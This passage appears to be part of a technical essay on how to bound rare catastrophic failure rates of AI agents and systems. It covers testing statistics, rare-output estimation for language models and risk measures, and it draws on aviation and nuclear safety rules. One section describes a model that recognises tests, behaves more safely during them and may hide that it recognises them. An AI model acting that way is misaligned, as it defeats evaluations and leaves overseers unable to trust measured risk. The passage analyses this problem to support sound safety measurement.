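At 95% confidence, 300 tests without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1%, and 30,000 put it at 1 in 10,000. If one of N tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, so reaching 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 tests. The remaining 5% chance of error also matters when many systems take the same test. Of 20 systems that fail slightly more often than the limit allows, about one would pass by luck.

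By the same rule, showing that a system causes at most one catastrophe per century takes about three centuries of operation without one, or an equivalent number of tests. For a company whose agents complete a million tasks a day, the equivalent is about 110 billion tests.

### Testing the parts and testing the whole

Suppose a system of n components may cause a catastrophe with probability at most ε, and each component gets an equal share of that limit, ε/n. Showing that one component meets its share takes 3n/ε tests, so certifying all of them takes

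$$n\times\frac{3n}{\varepsilon}=\frac{3n^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

Testing the whole system takes only 3/ε runs. With 20 components and a limit of ε = 1 in 10,000, that is 30,000 runs, while testing the components separately takes 12 million.

Much of this testing is needed only because each component is certified separately. If each component is tested M times, the probability of seeing no failures in any of them is about e^(−M(q₁+…+qₙ)), where qᵢ is the failure probability of component i. If no test fails, the combined results therefore bound the sum of the failure probabilities at 3/M with 95% confidence, so 30,000 tests of each component are enough to bound it at 1 in 10,000.

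| Method | Tests | Times a component runs, in total |
|---|---|---|
| Certify each component against its own share | 600,000 of each component | 12 million |
| Combine the results of all component tests | 30,000 of each component | 600,000 |
| Run the whole system | 30,000 runs | 600,000 |

The last row assumes that each run uses every component once. Separate certification takes 20 times as much computing because testers have to show that each component stays within its own small share of the limit. This is more testing than is needed to show that the total is within the limit. If the components' failure probabilities added up to more than the limit, the chance of passing all 12 million tests would be less than one in 10²⁶. The extra tests are still useful to a company that sells a component to many system builders, who need a guarantee about that component alone.

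Component tests also show which part failed, and they let testers deliberately put a component in a bad situation that would rarely arise in a full run. When one component changes, a developer who combines component results can retest that component 30,000 times and reuse the results for the other 19.

However, component tests can't find harm that arises only when components are combined, such as the salary leak. Those two agents leak a file on 2% of days, so testing the whole system for 150 days would have a 95% chance of revealing the leak.

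Tests of the whole system can miss common shocks because the runs may not be independent. If a developer carries out 30,000 runs in one week, they all use the same model version and cloud provider, so they provide almost no evidence about the risk from a faulty update the following month. For a swarm with a daily limit, each run has to represent a day of the whole swarm, so 30,000 runs in real time would take 82 years. Simulating those days is faster, but the simulation contains only the shocks that someone thought to include.

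A third option is to calculate the system's risk from a statistical model. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, criticises AI evaluations for focusing on models in isolation. He proposes giving each step of a workflow its own loss distribution, choosing how the steps depend on one another, and simulating the total loss many times. If an AI component has no data, he borrows data from something similar. For an AI-controlled warehouse robot, the modeller might start with data on conventional robots and add a small probability of an extreme failure. Experts choose that probability until real data arrive, so at first the simulated tail mostly reflects their judgement.

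### Why testing can't show ultra-low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten.

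Copies of an AI agent are cheaper, and running a million at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to just over a year. Establishing a 95% confidence bound on the failure rate would take about three times as long. Every copy would need realistic inputs, and someone would have to judge the results. Butler and Finelli point out that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

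Their calculations also show when accelerated testing can work. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives one input a day needs only 1.3 years, because each test covers a full day of operation. Testing might therefore be able to establish a very low hourly failure rate for an AI agent that makes one critical decision a day, if each test of that decision were quick and realistic.

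Testing can still take far too long when developers fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. Extending the trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the one-in-a-billion target. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing.

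Redundancy can reduce the testing needed, but only if components fail independently. If harm requires two components to fail and their failures are independent, fewer than 100,000 successful tests of each would bound each failure rate at about 1 in 32,000 and the joint rate at one in a billion. But experiments had already contradicted independence for separately written programs, and Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming it at such low failure rates. Without that assumption, showing that two components fail together less than once in a billion runs takes as many joint tests as showing it for the whole system.

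Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate that way.

### Finding rare outputs with fewer samples

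These limits apply to testers who can only run a system and count failures. Someone with access to a language model's internals can do better, because the model assigns a probability to every possible output, including rare ones.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* why a single answer is a poor test. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely answer, but responded harmfully at least once to 74% when it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

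To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make it more willing to comply, collected answers from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change. If P(x) is the probability of answer x under the original model and U(x) its probability under the unsafe one, the estimate from k answers is

$$\hat q=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{U(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

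where h(x) is 1 if an AI judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers with probability 1 in 10,000 and the unsafe one with probability 1 in 10, and that every harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe model. Among 500 answers from the unsafe model, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as one thousandth of a failure, which gives the correct estimate of 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original model would probably include no harmful ones at all.

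In the experiments, the method produced estimates that matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But the researchers could check it only against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and it misses any harm that the judge misses. The experiments covered single answers, not agents that carry out long tasks.

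They also showed that the result depends strongly on wording. Phi-4 had an estimated probability of 5 in a trillion of responding harmfully to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the probability was 0.15%, about 300 million times as high. A precise estimate for one request is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to millions of users.

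Other methods estimate a rare event's probability in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten, each much easier to estimate. The method starts from typical internal states of the model, keeps those closest to producing the rare output, generates similar ones and repeats. The events were single words or word fragments that models with one to four layers almost never predicted, so the work is still far from measuring catastrophes.

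Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depends on which errors matter more. Their method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. An older method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be in a safety audit. Some earlier methods often found no input that caused the event and so returned an estimate of exactly zero, which a developer could easily mistake for proof of safety.

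Dorman, Gillman and colleagues argue in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that developers can adapt many more such methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry. According to Angell and colleagues, that paper's experiments measured the readability of children's stories from a small model rather than harmful behaviour.

### Forecasting from test scale to deployment scale

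A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how much worse the worst request would be at the larger scale. For each test request, they estimated the probability that the model would respond in a particular harmful way. They then fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities, after transforming them as suggested by extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and other rare extremes.

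In their model, if p is the highest probability of a harmful answer among n requests, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 3.1 and then 2.0, so the worst of 100,000 requests should have about a 13% chance.

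The researchers tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test requests.

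The choice of method mattered even more when they predicted how often a request would be especially dangerous, even though none of the test requests had been that dangerous. A curve that describes ordinary requests well can be very inaccurate in the tail. Predictions were typically off by a factor of six or seven with the extreme-value method and by a factor of between 2,000 and 11,000 with the simpler one.

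These results are encouraging for a developer who needs to know whether a risk is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. They are less useful for checking whether a risk is within an exact limit, because a tenfold difference can separate a clear pass from a clear failure. The largest forecasts covered deployments about a thousand times the size of the test set, but a popular model may receive millions of times as many requests as its developer tested.

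Jones and colleagues also assumed that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues made the same assumption when they used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. Neither experiment included attackers who change their approach after seeing how the model responds.

### Models that recognise tests

The assumption also fails if the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves more safely then. In that case, tests will underestimate its failure rate in use, however many the developer runs.

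Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never fails on those, but behaves on the rest as it would in real use. Then 30,000 successes are worth only 3,000, and the 95% bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. In general, if the model recognises a share r of the tests, the bound becomes

$$q \;\le\; \frac{3}{(1-r)N}.$$

If r is 1, the tests provide no evidence about real use. The correction also requires an estimate of r. A developer may not be able to get one by asking the model, because a model that behaves differently in tests may also hide that it recognises them.

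Splitting a system into components doesn't remove this error and may make it worse. A component tested with scripted messages instead of real ones from other components may recognise the test more easily than it would in a realistic run of the whole system. If all the components use the same model, they may recognise tests in the same way, which would make all their results too optimistic. Combining those results would produce a tighter bound without correcting the error.

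Importance sampling and extreme-value forecasts both rely on the model's behaviour on test inputs, which may differ from the inputs it receives in real use. Jones and colleagues suggest continually estimating the highest probabilities during deployment and updating the forecast. This reduces the gap between test and real inputs, but it can reveal a danger only after some users have faced it.

### Why expected shortfall is harder to check

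So far, the aim has been to estimate how often a failure happens. Expected shortfall (ES) also depends on how bad the failure is, so ES is harder to estimate than value-at-risk (VaR).

Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 1,000 on each run and otherwise loses nothing. At level 0.999, its VaR is 0 and its ES is 10. A tester runs it 10,000 times and estimates ES by averaging the ten worst results. There is about a 90% chance that the loss never occurs, which gives an estimate of 0. If the loss occurs once, the estimate is 100. The ES estimate is therefore almost always either far too low or ten times too high, while the VaR estimate is virtually always correct.

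Yamai and Yoshiba (2002) found that expected shortfall (ES) needs a larger sample than value at risk (VaR) for the same accuracy. *Why risk is so hard to measure* (Danielsson and Zhou, 2015) found that financial risk forecasts were extremely uncertain when samples were small.

A firm limit on losses makes the task easier. If no run can lose more than M and N tests produce no losses, then with 95% confidence

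$$\mathrm{ES}_p \;\le\; \frac{3M}{N(1-p)},$$

as long as 3/N is at most 1−p. For an agent that can spend at most $1,000, showing that ES at level 0.99 is at most $10 takes 30,000 tests. Reducing its spending limit to $100 cuts the number to 3,000.

A regulator may also want to check a developer's risk figures against later experience, which bankers call backtesting. For VaR at level 0.99, the regulator can count how often the loss exceeds the forecast. If the forecast is right and losses vary continuously, this should happen about 1% of the time. Wang explains that the regulator can do this without knowing the model behind the forecast, but that ES has no equally simple check.

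One reason is that ES isn't elicitable. A quantity is elicitable if there is a scoring rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true value. Squared error is such a rule for the average. For VaR at level p, the rule multiplies the difference between the loss and the forecast by p when the loss is higher and by 1−p when it is lower. Gneiting showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) that no such rule exists for ES.

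For example, suppose one component always loses 50, and another loses 100 with probability 0.5% and otherwise nothing. Both have an ES of 50 at level 0.99, so a scoring rule that rewarded forecasting the true ES would give 50 the best expected score for each. That forecast would then also score best for a system that uses one of the two at random with equal probability, because a forecast's expected score for that system is the average of its expected scores for the two components. But in the worst 1% of that system's outcomes, a quarter of the losses are 100 and the rest are 50, so its true ES is 62.5 and the rule would reward a forecaster for understating it.

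ES can still be checked. In *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015), Fissler and Ziegel proved that a scoring rule can reward honest forecasts of VaR and ES when the forecaster reports both. In *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015), Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting proposed using such scores to test whether one set of forecasts is significantly better than another. A regulator could therefore require both numbers from a developer and compare them with a standard model's forecasts.

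Risk measures for whole systems can have the same problem. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) shows that a measure listing every way of dividing capital among institutions that would bring the system's ES to zero or below generally isn't elicitable either. Whatever the scoring rule, if catastrophes happen once in 100,000 runs, a regulator needs several hundred thousand runs before the scores reflect them reliably.

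### When the average loss is infinite

Some kinds of loss have such heavy tails that ES doesn't exist as a finite number. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which

$$P(L>x)=x^{-\alpha},\qquad x\ge 1.$$

A smaller α means a heavier tail, and if α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. The ES is then infinite too, because it averages the largest losses. A component with such losses cannot meet any finite ES limit, and subadditivity gives only an infinite upper bound on the ES of the whole system.

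Spreading a risk among several components makes value at risk (VaR) worse when the losses are independent and have the same Pareto distribution with α at most 1, which makes the average loss infinite. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves that a weighted average of several such losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount above the minimum, so its VaR is higher at every level. The paper also proves that spreading a risk cannot raise VaR at every level when the average loss is finite.

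Suppose a company replaces one agent that holds all its records with ten independent agents that each hold a tenth. Each agent's losses are a tenth as large, but there are ten chances of a loss. With α = 0.5, a loss ten times larger is about a third as likely, so each new agent is about a third as likely as the single agent to cause a given large loss. Together, the ten agents are about three times as likely as the single agent to cause it, and the VaR at level 0.99 rises from 10,000 to about 100,000.

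*Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness* (Ibragimov, 2009) found a similar reversal for another family of extremely heavy-tailed distributions. It also showed that spreading risk still has its usual benefits when tails are only moderately heavy.

Estimates of α below 1 are not unusual for disasters. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from both cyber incidents and nuclear accidents, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. The cyber figures are probably the most relevant to AI agents, but they come from incidents in which people usually made the decisions.

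Real losses can't be infinite, since there is a limit to how much money can be lost and how many people can be harmed. Chen and Wang reply that infinite-mean models can still fit the observed losses best, and that cutting off the tail at an arbitrary point can mislead. *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* (Ibragimov and Walden, 2007) showed that spreading risk can still be harmful when losses are capped, if the cap is high enough. How high it must be depends on the number of risks and the heaviness of their tails. With enough separate risks, spreading becomes beneficial again.

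*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) gives the levels at which spreading risk still raises VaR. The table applies this result to α = 0.5 and compares one agent that holds all the records with two independent agents that hold half each. In the capped columns, the single agent can lose at most 1 million and each of the two at most 500,000.

| Measure | One agent, no cap | Two agents, no cap | One agent, capped | Two agents, capped |
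|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 0.99 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| VaR at 0.9995 | 4 million | 8 million | 1 million | 500,000 |
| ES at 0.99 | Infinite | Infinite | 190,000 | 180,000 |

With the cap, splitting still doubles the VaR at every level up to about 0.998, although it halves the VaR at 0.9995. The cap makes ES finite, and splitting lowers it slightly, as subadditivity requires. A real upper limit therefore makes ES usable in principle.

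The answer depends heavily on the largest possible loss. If the single agent could lose 100 million instead of 1 million, its ES at 0.99 would rise from 190,000 to about 2 million, while its VaR would stay at 10,000. Losses above 1 million occur once in 1,000 runs in this example, so a few hundred tests could easily fail to reveal the difference. For an agent that makes payments, a developer can choose a loss limit and enforce it in code. For a cyberattack or a large data leak, nobody knows the limit in advance, so any estimate of ES depends partly on a guess about the worst possible loss.

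## Do existing safety rules limit the part or the whole?

Most existing safety rules set limits at a level between the single component and the whole system. Aviation authorities limit the probability of each kind of catastrophic failure on an aircraft, and US nuclear regulators have usually judged reactors one at a time, even when several share a site. Both also have rules about shared causes of failure, which separate numerical limits can miss. AI laws and company policies mostly assess one model at a time. Their thresholds usually describe what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm, so they can't be added up into a total risk.

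### Where one in a billion comes from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants each catastrophic failure condition of an airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft caused by one or more faults, such as losing all control of the elevators. It is catastrophic if it would kill at least two people, which usually means losing the aircraft.

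The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, traces the number to British regulators' work on the supersonic airliner Concorde. In the 1960s, they estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. They concluded that system failures should cause a severe accident on Concorde less than once per ten million flight hours. Checking this total directly would have meant analysing every hazard together, which they considered impractical. Instead, they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

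$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 10\%}{100}=\frac{10^{-7}}{100}=10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}.$$

One in a billion is therefore the risk budget for each condition. If an aircraft has at most 100 such conditions and each stays within its budget, their total probability is at most one in ten million per flight hour, by the union bound.

The budget applies to the failure condition, not to any component, so a manufacturer has to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of faults that could cause the condition. In one of the guide's examples, seven combinations can cause the same catastrophe, and their probabilities add up to about 2.2 in a billion per flight of 2.5 hours, or 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, which is just within the limit. Manufacturers don't normally go on to add up the probabilities of all the failure conditions, because the fixed budget replaced attempts to do that.

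### What if there are more than 100 conditions?

The guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of conditions. The FAA also accepts a calculated probability of up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion, since data on component failures are imprecise. The table gives the upper bound on catastrophes per ten million flight hours.

| Catastrophic failure conditions | Each exactly at the limit | Each at three times the limit |
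|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 300 | 3 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30 |

With 300 conditions, each at three times the limit, system failures alone could cause almost as many severe accidents as British regulators attributed to all causes in the 1960s.

The number of failure conditions can rise because an aircraft gains new functions or because an analyst divides the same dangers more finely. If someone split one failure condition into two, each would get its own limit of one in a billion. The same weakness lets a developer split one failing component into two that pass. The FAA's guidance makes such a split harder by defining conditions by their effects on the aircraft. For complex systems, it recommends starting with the functions of the whole aircraft and asking what would happen if each one failed.

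The FAA describes a condition that meets the limit as one that nobody expects to happen during the operating life of all aircraft of that type. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 75,000 hours, for a total of 75 million hours. A condition exactly at the limit has about a 7% chance of ever happening in that fleet. But with 100 such conditions, the expected number of catastrophes is 7.5, and at least one is almost certain.

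The FAA warns that its numbers are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them because aircraft in service remain acceptably safe. This record doesn't show that 100 was the right count, since manufacturers also have to follow other design rules and many conditions may be far less likely than the limit allows. An AI developer who borrowed the figure of one in a billion would lack the decades of experience that support its use in aviation.

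### Aviation rules that do not depend on the count

The FAA doesn't allow an aircraft design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, even if the calculated probability of that failure is below one in a billion. It makes an exception for a failure that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but a manufacturer can't use a probability calculation to claim the exception. The FAA also treats several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. Under a similar rule for AI, two copies of one model that check each other's work would probably count as one safeguard.

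Manufacturers look for shared causes in three ways. They examine each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby, study events outside the systems themselves, such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and check for common errors in specification, design, manufacturing and maintenance. They also have to consider whether several minor failures could combine into a serious one. A final assessment then combines the studies of each system to check that the aircraft as a whole meets the requirements. These steps partly address interactions between systems, but they don't set a limit on the total probability of a catastrophe.

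The extra rules matter because an average over all flights can look acceptable while a few flights take off with almost no protection. In the worked example with seven combinations, the total probability is within the limit, but the design still breaks the extra rules. One fault can remain hidden for 1,000 flight hours, and its probability is 4 in 1,000, above the limit of 1 in 1,000 for such faults. Another hidden fault would leave the aircraft one failure away from disaster, and the probability of that failure is also too high.

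The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) sets the limits on hidden faults, updating criteria that dated from 1970. Earlier regulations could allow an aircraft to have a hidden fault that would be catastrophic in combination with one more. They also set different criteria for different systems. As electronics connected those systems, hazards could arise that no rule covered, and manufacturers were sometimes unsure which rule applied. The new rule applies the same criteria to most systems and requires manufacturers to consider how a system failure could affect the aircraft's structure. Separate standards for AI models, tools and cloud services could leave similar gaps.

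The FAA's guidance reserves numerical limits for hazards that can be controlled statistically, such as worn-out parts. For complex systems, exhaustive testing may be impossible, so the FAA accepts a disciplined development process as evidence that there are few design errors. The one-in-a-billion limit has never been a measured failure rate for software. The FAA doesn't consider numerical estimates of crew errors feasible either. A language model's mistakes are more like design errors or human errors than like worn-out parts, so the aviation limit is an awkward precedent for AI.

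### A safety goal for each reactor or each site?

Under safety goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set in 1986, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to either the average nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident or the local population's risk of dying of cancer. But a site can have several reactors, and the NRC's policy used both "plant" and "site". Fleming's *On The Issue of Integrated Risk* argues that the goals should cover the whole site because its neighbours face the danger from every reactor on it.

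NRC staff had always judged risk per reactor. *Second Status Paper on the Staff's Proposed Regulatory Structure for New Plant* (Reyes, 2005) says this seemed reasonable when no site had more than three licensed reactors and many reactors were well within the safety goals. Modular plants again raised the question of whether to judge risk per reactor, because as many as eight small reactors might replace one large one.

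The staff considered three options. The first was to keep judging each reactor separately. The second was to divide the limit on the yearly chance of core damage (serious damage to a reactor's fuel) among the modules. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the first option would allow an eight-module plant a total of 8 in 10,000, while the second would limit each module to 1 in 80,000. Fleming points out that the second option ignores the smaller amount of radioactive material in a small reactor.

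The staff preferred a third option, which considers the modules' combined risk. It would take the size of the reactors into account when judging how well the plant limits the consequences of accidents, but not how well it prevents them. Fleming found it unclear how the proposal would work in practice, and the staff did not ask the Commission to approve it at that stage.

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed that the health goals should apply to the whole site, but did not agree on a limit for core damage. One view was that this limit should depend on the number of reactors in the country. That makes sense if the concern is how often the country will have a nuclear accident, since a limit per site would allow more accidents as the number of sites grew. The same question arises for an AI model that thousands of companies use, because each company could keep its own risk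 low while the total risk from the model kept increasing.

The dispute has not produced a numerical limit for multi-reactor accidents. Lauron (2023) confirmed in *NRC Staff Responses to Questions re* that an applicant doesn't have to build a risk model covering several reactors, but must search systematically for accidents that could affect more than one. In *Multi-Module Risk Assessments*, Wishart, Thornsbury and Maioli (2026) note that international regulators have also pointed to a lack of accepted criteria for multi-reactor risk. Wishart and colleagues also find no clear line between a "unit" and a "module". Some older Canadian plants with several large reactors that share structures could meet the NRC's draft definition of a multi-module station, although people usually associate modules with small reactors.

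### What two reactors share

Two studies estimated how often both reactors on a site would suffer core damage. The first, published in 1983 and reported by Fleming, covered the planned Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, whose second reactor was never finished. *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) gives results from the second, which covered an existing site with two nearly identical reactors, as it was in 2012. The table shows expected events per 100,000 years of operation.

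| Event | Seabrook study | NRC study |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage at a given reactor | 23 | 12.5 |
| Core damage at both | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Core damage at both in the same year, if the reactors were independent | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Core damage at one or both | 43 | 24 |

Accidents that involve both reactors at once are rare, but they are several hundred times as frequent as they would be if the reactors failed independently. This surprised the Seabrook analysts, because the two reactors shared very little equipment. Fleming describes them as probably about as independent as two reactors can be.

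Earthquakes are the main shared cause, accounting for 88% of double accidents in the Seabrook study and 53% in the NRC's. Loss of cooling water from the plant's service water system accounts for another 25% in the NRC study. Ordinary disturbances are much less likely to damage both reactors. The regional power grid fails about once in 160 years, but only about one in 6,000 of these failures damages both cores. An earthquake in the second-strongest category happens about once in four million years and damages both cores 94% of the time. A developer who studied only the most frequent shared disturbances to an AI system could similarly miss the ones that matter most.

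Adding the two reactors' separate accident rates slightly overstates the rate for the site, because it double-counts accidents that damage both cores. For Seabrook, the sum is 46 per 100,000 years, compared with 43 accidents that damage at least one core. The sum is therefore a safe upper bound on this measure.

They are not a safe guide to the number of deaths. For one type of release, Fleming reports that doubling the amount of radioactive material made at least one early death about five times as likely. A single damaged reactor would give many people nearby a high dose that is still too low to kill quickly, and a second release would push some of them above the lethal level. Harm can therefore grow faster than the number of failed reactors, as in the hospital example.

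Both studies had little data on how failures coincide. The Seabrook analysts assumed that an earthquake that broke a component in one reactor would break the matching component in the other. Cooper and Kuritzky made a similar assumption for many earthquake failures. For most other equipment failures with a shared cause within one reactor, they assumed a 20% chance that the cause would also affect the other. They chose these values to be cautious, so the true rate of double accidents may be lower. Fleming thinks better methods could change the Seabrook numbers considerably, but not enough to make double accidents negligible.

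The NRC project also examined the pools that hold used fuel. Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, describe a strong earthquake after which both reactors and the pools need the same portable pumps, water supplies and staff. They define integrated site risk as the combined risk from all radiation sources on the site, but did not calculate it. Some inputs were missing, and they expected accidents that affect several sources at once to give new insights that a total would not.

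They estimate that the earthquake would cause simultaneous releases from the reactors and pools about once in 32 million years. Averaged over time, its contribution to a nearby resident's risk of fatal cancer is less than a thousandth of the risk from one operating reactor. But if it happened, that resident's risk would be about twice as high as in an accident involving only the two reactors.

### Six small reactors in one pool

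The NRC has applied its multi-module review to NuScale's design, which puts up to six small reactors, called modules, in one pool of water. According to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation*, NuScale estimated that internal faults would damage two or more modules about 20% as often as they would a given module. It calculated this by multiplying the probabilities in its single-module model by adjustment factors that relied heavily on engineering judgment. The NRC's staff acknowledged the large uncertainty but accepted the estimate at the design stage.

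The company did not quantify multi-module risk from earthquakes, floods or storms, but argued that each module has its own safety systems, which move to a safe state without electricity or operator action. But all the modules rely on the same pool for cooling, so several reactors could melt if an earthquake destroyed it. The NRC's staff therefore checked that the pool could survive an earthquake much stronger than the one the plant was designed for.

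Modularity also creates a new kind of accident, which tests of each reactor in its normal position would not have revealed. A crane lifts a whole reactor module and carries it through the pool for refuelling. Dropping a module accounts for more than a third of the design's estimated core damage frequency. A falling module could also hit an operating one, so the NRC examined whether the operating reactor would shut down and cool itself safely.

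The staff aimed to confirm that the design did not pose a significantly greater risk than existing sites with several reactors. The accident frequency goals are 1 in 10,000 per year for core damage and 1 in a million for a large release, but the multi-module review did not set a separate numerical limit on accidents at two or more modules. The review worked mainly by finding what the modules share and changing or strengthening it.

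### How engineers allow for common causes

A simpler method is common in industrial safety. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, uses a beta factor, the share of a component's dangerous failures that come from causes that also disable its backup. Write c for this share and q for the probability that one component fails. The probability that both fail is then approximately

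$$P(\text{both fail})\approx c\,q+\big((1-c)\,q\big)^2.$$

Suppose two components each fail with probability 1 in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail with probability 1 in a million. With a beta factor of 5%, meaning that 5% of each component's failures come from a cause that disables both, the probability is about 51 in a million. Adding a third component with the same shared weakness reduces it only to about 50 in a million, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the common cause.

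The 2010 edition of the standard gives typical beta factors between 0.5% and 10% for pairs of components. Engineers choose a value by scoring features such as physical separation, different technologies and independent maintenance. These values would be very optimistic for copies of an AI model. The 92% that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured for two agents running the same model includes errors passed from one agent to the other, so it isn't a beta factor. It is still a strong reason not to use values meant for industrial hardware.

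The basic method also assumes that a common cause disables every component it could reach. The Seabrook analysts found this too crude for the plant's emergency diesel generators, two for each reactor. They judged that only one of the eight relevant common-cause events in their data would have disabled all four generators. The other seven would have affected the two at a single reactor. A swarm operator could similarly distinguish a faulty update that reaches one group of agents from a cloud failure that stops them all.

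ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, assigns each safety requirement a level from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers can divide a level D requirement between two components and develop each to level B, but only if they show that the components are sufficiently independent. This means that a failure of one won't cause the other to fail and that no plausible common cause would make both fail.

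Two copies of the same software generally do not qualify, because a design error would affect both. The division also leaves the limit on random hardware failures unchanged. For a level D safety goal, this limit is typically 1 in 100 million per hour for all the relevant hardware together. Engineers can therefore relax the development process for each component without increasing the total allowance for hardware failures. This avoids the central problem with separate probability limits, at least for failures that engineers can count.

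### From risk limits to capability thresholds

AI developers have mostly chosen a different kind of limit, called a capability threshold. It describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, such as substantially helping a person with little training make a biological weapon. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed that developers first decide what likelihood and severity of harm is acceptable, then use that decision to help set capability thresholds. For now, developers would rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because estimates of risk were too unreliable. Aviation regulators similarly started with a limit on accidents and turned it into something engineers could check.

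The limit for each model depends on how many models and kinds of risk share the total. Suppose society accepted a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an AI catastrophe, and ten comparable models each posed three kinds of catastrophic risk. Divided equally, the limit for each kind of risk from each model would be about 1 in 300,000 per year. If the number of models doubled, that limit would have to halve, even if no individual model had changed. A fixed capability threshold would not reflect this.

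### What AI laws measure

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models, not to the AI systems that companies build with them. Under the chapter, developers should still consider what software others may integrate a model into and how much computing power the model may have.

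For each systemic risk a developer identifies, such as help with weapons or a loss of human control, the chapter calls for risk tiers or other criteria to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. The developer must then decide whether each risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. Judging the overall risk is a step towards assessing the whole, but it covers all the risks from one model, not the risk from several models working together. The chapter sets no formula for combining the risks and no maximum probability for the total.

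California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a "single incident" in which a model does one of several things, such as helping to make a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

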